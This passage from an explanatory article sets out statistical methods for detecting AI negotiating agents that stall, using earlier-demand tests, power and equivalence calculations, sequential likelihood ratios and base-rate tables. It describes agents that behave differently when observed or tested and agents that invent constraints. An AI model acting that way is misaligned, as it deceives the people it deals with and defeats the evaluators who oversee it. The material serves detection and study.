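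An agent that demands certain terms indicates that it would accept them. A sincere agent should also become less selective as the deadline approaches, because fewer offers remain. If it would have signed at $850 in round 30, it should normally sign at $850 in round 90. The test is particularly useful against an agent that began sincerely and now asks for an impossible price, because its log still contains an earlier, affordable demand.

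US labour law shows why one refusal isn't enough to show stalling. In a ruling published by Justia, an appeals court held that a company did not have to reinstate a wage proposal the union had rejected, because requiring this would make effective give-and-take bargaining almost impossible. OpenJurist's *San Antonio Machine Supply Corporation v. National Labor Relations Board* includes a trial examiner's finding of bad faith against a company that had repudiated agreements already reached and abruptly changed its position without explanation. A seller that withdraws an unaccepted offer is therefore in a different position from one that refuses to confirm a price the buyer has accepted.

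Several innocent changes could explain a refusal:

- The seller's fallback has improved, for example because another customer has offered $950.
- The seller's costs have risen, or it has sold the laptop.
- The earlier price was a temporary quote or a mistake.
- The buyer's willingness to pay the old price suggests that it would pay more. In the laptop example, this can't explain a refusal of $900, because no higher price is possible.

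A language model may also have misunderstood the state of the negotiation. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (2026) includes a category for agents that are wrong about which offers are active, accepted or final. Another covers agents that present a user's mild preference as a strict requirement, which could make a flexible agent look immovable. Before counting a refusal, the buyer should restate the full terms, confirm that they are available and ask for a reason. If the seller mentions another customer, the buyer can ask for evidence, since language models sometimes invent constraints.

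Repeating the test in separate negotiations makes it less likely that a temporary circumstance explains the refusals. If sincere sellers refuse their own earlier terms 5% of the time, the chance of at least two refusals in three independent trials is 0.7%. The trials aren't independent if they all take place while the same customer is offering $950.

The test has a drawback even when the seller is sincere. If a seller learns that this buyer often returns to old demands, it has a reason to open high and wait. The buyer should therefore use the test rarely and at unpredictable times.

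### How to show that an agent didn't respond

In many of these tests, an agent's failure to respond to a change suggests stalling, but a non-significant difference is not enough to show that the agent failed to respond. Suppose raising the cost of delay makes sincere sellers offer an affordable price ten rounds earlier on average, with a standard deviation of 20 rounds. The observer tests a suspected seller in 20 negotiations at each cost and finds no significant difference. With so few negotiations, even a seller that responded as strongly as sincere sellers do would produce a significant difference only 35% of the time.

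To detect the ten-round response with 80% probability, the observer needs

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (20/10)² ≈ 63

negotiations at each cost. The figure 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and 0.84 from the 80% power. This sample is large enough to find a full response, but failing to find one still doesn't prove that the seller didn't respond.

An equivalence test reverses the null hypothesis, so the observer assumes that the seller responds by at least a certain margin and has to reject that assumption. The margin should be smaller than a sincere response, and the observer has to choose it before seeing the data. With a margin of five rounds, the observer can conclude that the seller barely responded if the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −5 and +5 rounds. With 20 negotiations at each cost, the interval would extend about ten rounds on either side of the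 estimate, so the test could never succeed.

If the seller truly doesn't respond, an 80% chance of showing it requires

2 × (1.645 + 1.282)² × (20/5)² ≈ 275

negotiations at each cost, or 550 in total. The observer could manage with 198 at each cost by ruling out only a response in the direction expected of a sincere seller. But if each buyer takes part in ten negotiations at one cost, and results for the same buyer have a correlation of 0.1, the required number rises from 275 to about 520.

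A successful equivalence test doesn't distinguish a staller from a Boulware program with a fixed exponent. The observer can therefore combine the equivalence test with the earlier-demand test, which the Boulware program would pass.

### Checking more than once

A buyer in a standoff will not want to wait for 550 negotiations and will probably check the evidence as it arrives. Each additional check raises the chance of a false alarm. Running an ordinary 5% test at five equally spaced points during data collection gives a total false-alarm rate of about 14%, and 20 checks raise it to about 25%.

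A running likelihood ratio lets an observer check for stalling after every trial while limiting false alarms. Suppose stallers refuse offers that meet their own earlier demands in 90% of trials, and sincere sellers do so in 5%. Each refusal is then 0.90/0.05 = 18 times as likely from a staller as from a sincere seller, and each acceptance is 0.10/0.95 = 0.105 times as likely. The observer multiplies these ratios together as the trials come in and flags the seller if the product reaches 20. A sincere seller has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, no matter how often the observer checks.

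One refusal gives 18, just short of the limit, and two give 324. A refusal followed by an acceptance gives only 1.9. The guarantee holds only if the trials are independent and the 5% refusal rate is correct. If sincere sellers actually refuse 20% of the time, they will refuse twice in a row in one case out of 25.

An observer who runs several tests also has to count the ones that found nothing. If ten independent indicators each have a 5% false-alarm rate, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will flag a sincere seller. The observer can avoid this problem by choosing one main test in advance and using the others as supporting evidence.

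### Why most flagged agents may be sincere

The probability that a flagged agent is stalling also depends on how common stallers are. Suppose 2% of agents stall, and a test flags 90% of stallers (its sensitivity) and clears 95% of sincere agents (its specificity). The table shows the expected results for 1,000 agents.

| | Stalling | Sincere | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 18 | 49 | 67 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 931 | 933 |
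| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Only 18 of the 67 flagged agents, or 27%, are stalling. The test is much better at clearing agents, since only 2 of the 933 it doesn't flag are stallers. If 30% of agents stalled, 89% of those flagged by the same test would be stallers.

Raising the test's sensitivity to 100% would increase the share of flagged agents that are stalling only from 27% to 29%. Reducing false alarms would increase it much more. For it to reach 90%, the test would have to clear about 99.8% of sincere agents.

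A second test can help if it makes different mistakes. If an equally accurate and independent test is run on the 67 flagged agents, it will flag about 16 of the stallers and two or three of the sincere agents, so 87% of those flagged twice will be stalling. But if all 49 false alarms were Hardliners, and both tests flag any agent that doesn't concede, the second test would flag the same 49 again and the share would stay at about 25%. The observer should therefore follow a test based on concessions with one based on willingness to sign.

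Nobody knows what share of negotiating agents stall, so the 2% is only an illustration. An observer should calculate the result for several plausible shares and treat a flag only as a reason to investigate unless the specificity is extremely high.

### Agents that adapt to the test

An agent that recognises a test can behave differently during it. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* studies a related effect, in which a negotiating agent's behaviour changes when its user is present. During an evaluation, a stalling agent might lower its price or respond to a change in the deadline, then stall with real buyers. Test negotiations should therefore look like ordinary ones and come at unpredictable times.

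Some tests are easier for a staller to pass than others. It can offer a small price cut without risking a sale if the buyer still can't afford the laptop. The earlier-demand test is harder to fake when the deal is binding, because the staller can pass only by signing the contract it wants to avoid. The buyer must therefore be prepared to complete the purchase. A staller that can tell when a deal is hypothetical could accept it without having to sell.

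An agent could also stall only occasionally. If it refuses its own earlier demands 90% of the time when stalling and 5% of the time when bargaining sincerely, an agent that stalls in one negotiation out of ten would refuse them in 0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 5% = 13.5% of trials. An observer would need roughly 60 trials for an 80% chance of distinguishing this from the sincere rate of 5%. The owner might change the model or the prompt over that many negotiations, and the early trials would then come from a different agent.

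### The lack of validation

No published study appears to have validated any of these tests on software agents known to stall. The sensitivities and specificities used here are therefore assumptions. *Organizational Control Layer* (Shi, Mo and colleagues, 2026) included ten language-model buyers instructed to waste time until the rounds ran out, but did not report their results separately. The classifier by Li and colleagues recognises bidding strategies and has no category for stalling.

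Liu's benchmark has a useful design for such a study because it repeats each situation with a stonewalling counterparty and a cooperative one. But the stonewallers are bluffing, so they count here as hard bargainers rather than stallers. Those that represent private individuals give way after two firm rejections, and those that represent institutions improve their terms when the agent escalates the dispute. The benchmark measures how well agents deal with them, not whether anyone can tell them from stallers. Experiments by Glozman and colleagues and by Kang did assign some people to negotiate insincerely, but the results may not apply to software.

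A validation study could use the pairing proposed for TERMS-Bench, in which stallers and sincere agents make the same offers, with an analyst who doesn't know which is which. It would also need many sincere agents. To show with 95% confidence that a test clears at least 95% of them, researchers would have to test 59 with no false alarms. To show the same for 99.8%, they would need about 1,500. The agents would have to differ from one another, since copies of one model would mostly repeat the same result.

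### Choosing a test for each indicator

The best test depends on which innocent explanation the observer most needs to rule out.

| Indicator | Innocent explanations | Test that best separates them from stalling |
|---|---|---|
| No concession for most of the session | Fixed late schedule; strong fallback | Randomise the deadline and see whether the first affordable offer moves with it |
| The same offer many times | Few bids meet the agent's target; the agent is waiting for a new offer | Offer a deal the agent demanded earlier |
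| Concessions stop partway through | The agent reached its limit or found another customer | Locate the change point, then offer an earlier demand |
| No movement at the deadline | The agent misjudged the time; it is a Hardliner | Show the clock, then accept the agent's current demand if the protocol requires confirmation |
| Deals come unusually late | Patience; patient opponents; a short wait costs nothing | Compare with sincere agents in the same role, then randomise the cost of delay |
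| Little response to a higher cost of delay | Fixed schedule; poor arithmetic; too few negotiations | Equivalence test with adequate power, followed by an earlier demand |
| Refusal of offers better than the presumed fallback | The real fallback is better; the agent expects a higher offer | Randomise the fallback in a test environment, with one round left |
| Refusal of the agent's own earlier demand | New customer; higher costs; expired quote; confusion about which offers are active | Restate the terms, ask for a reason and repeat in separate negotiations |
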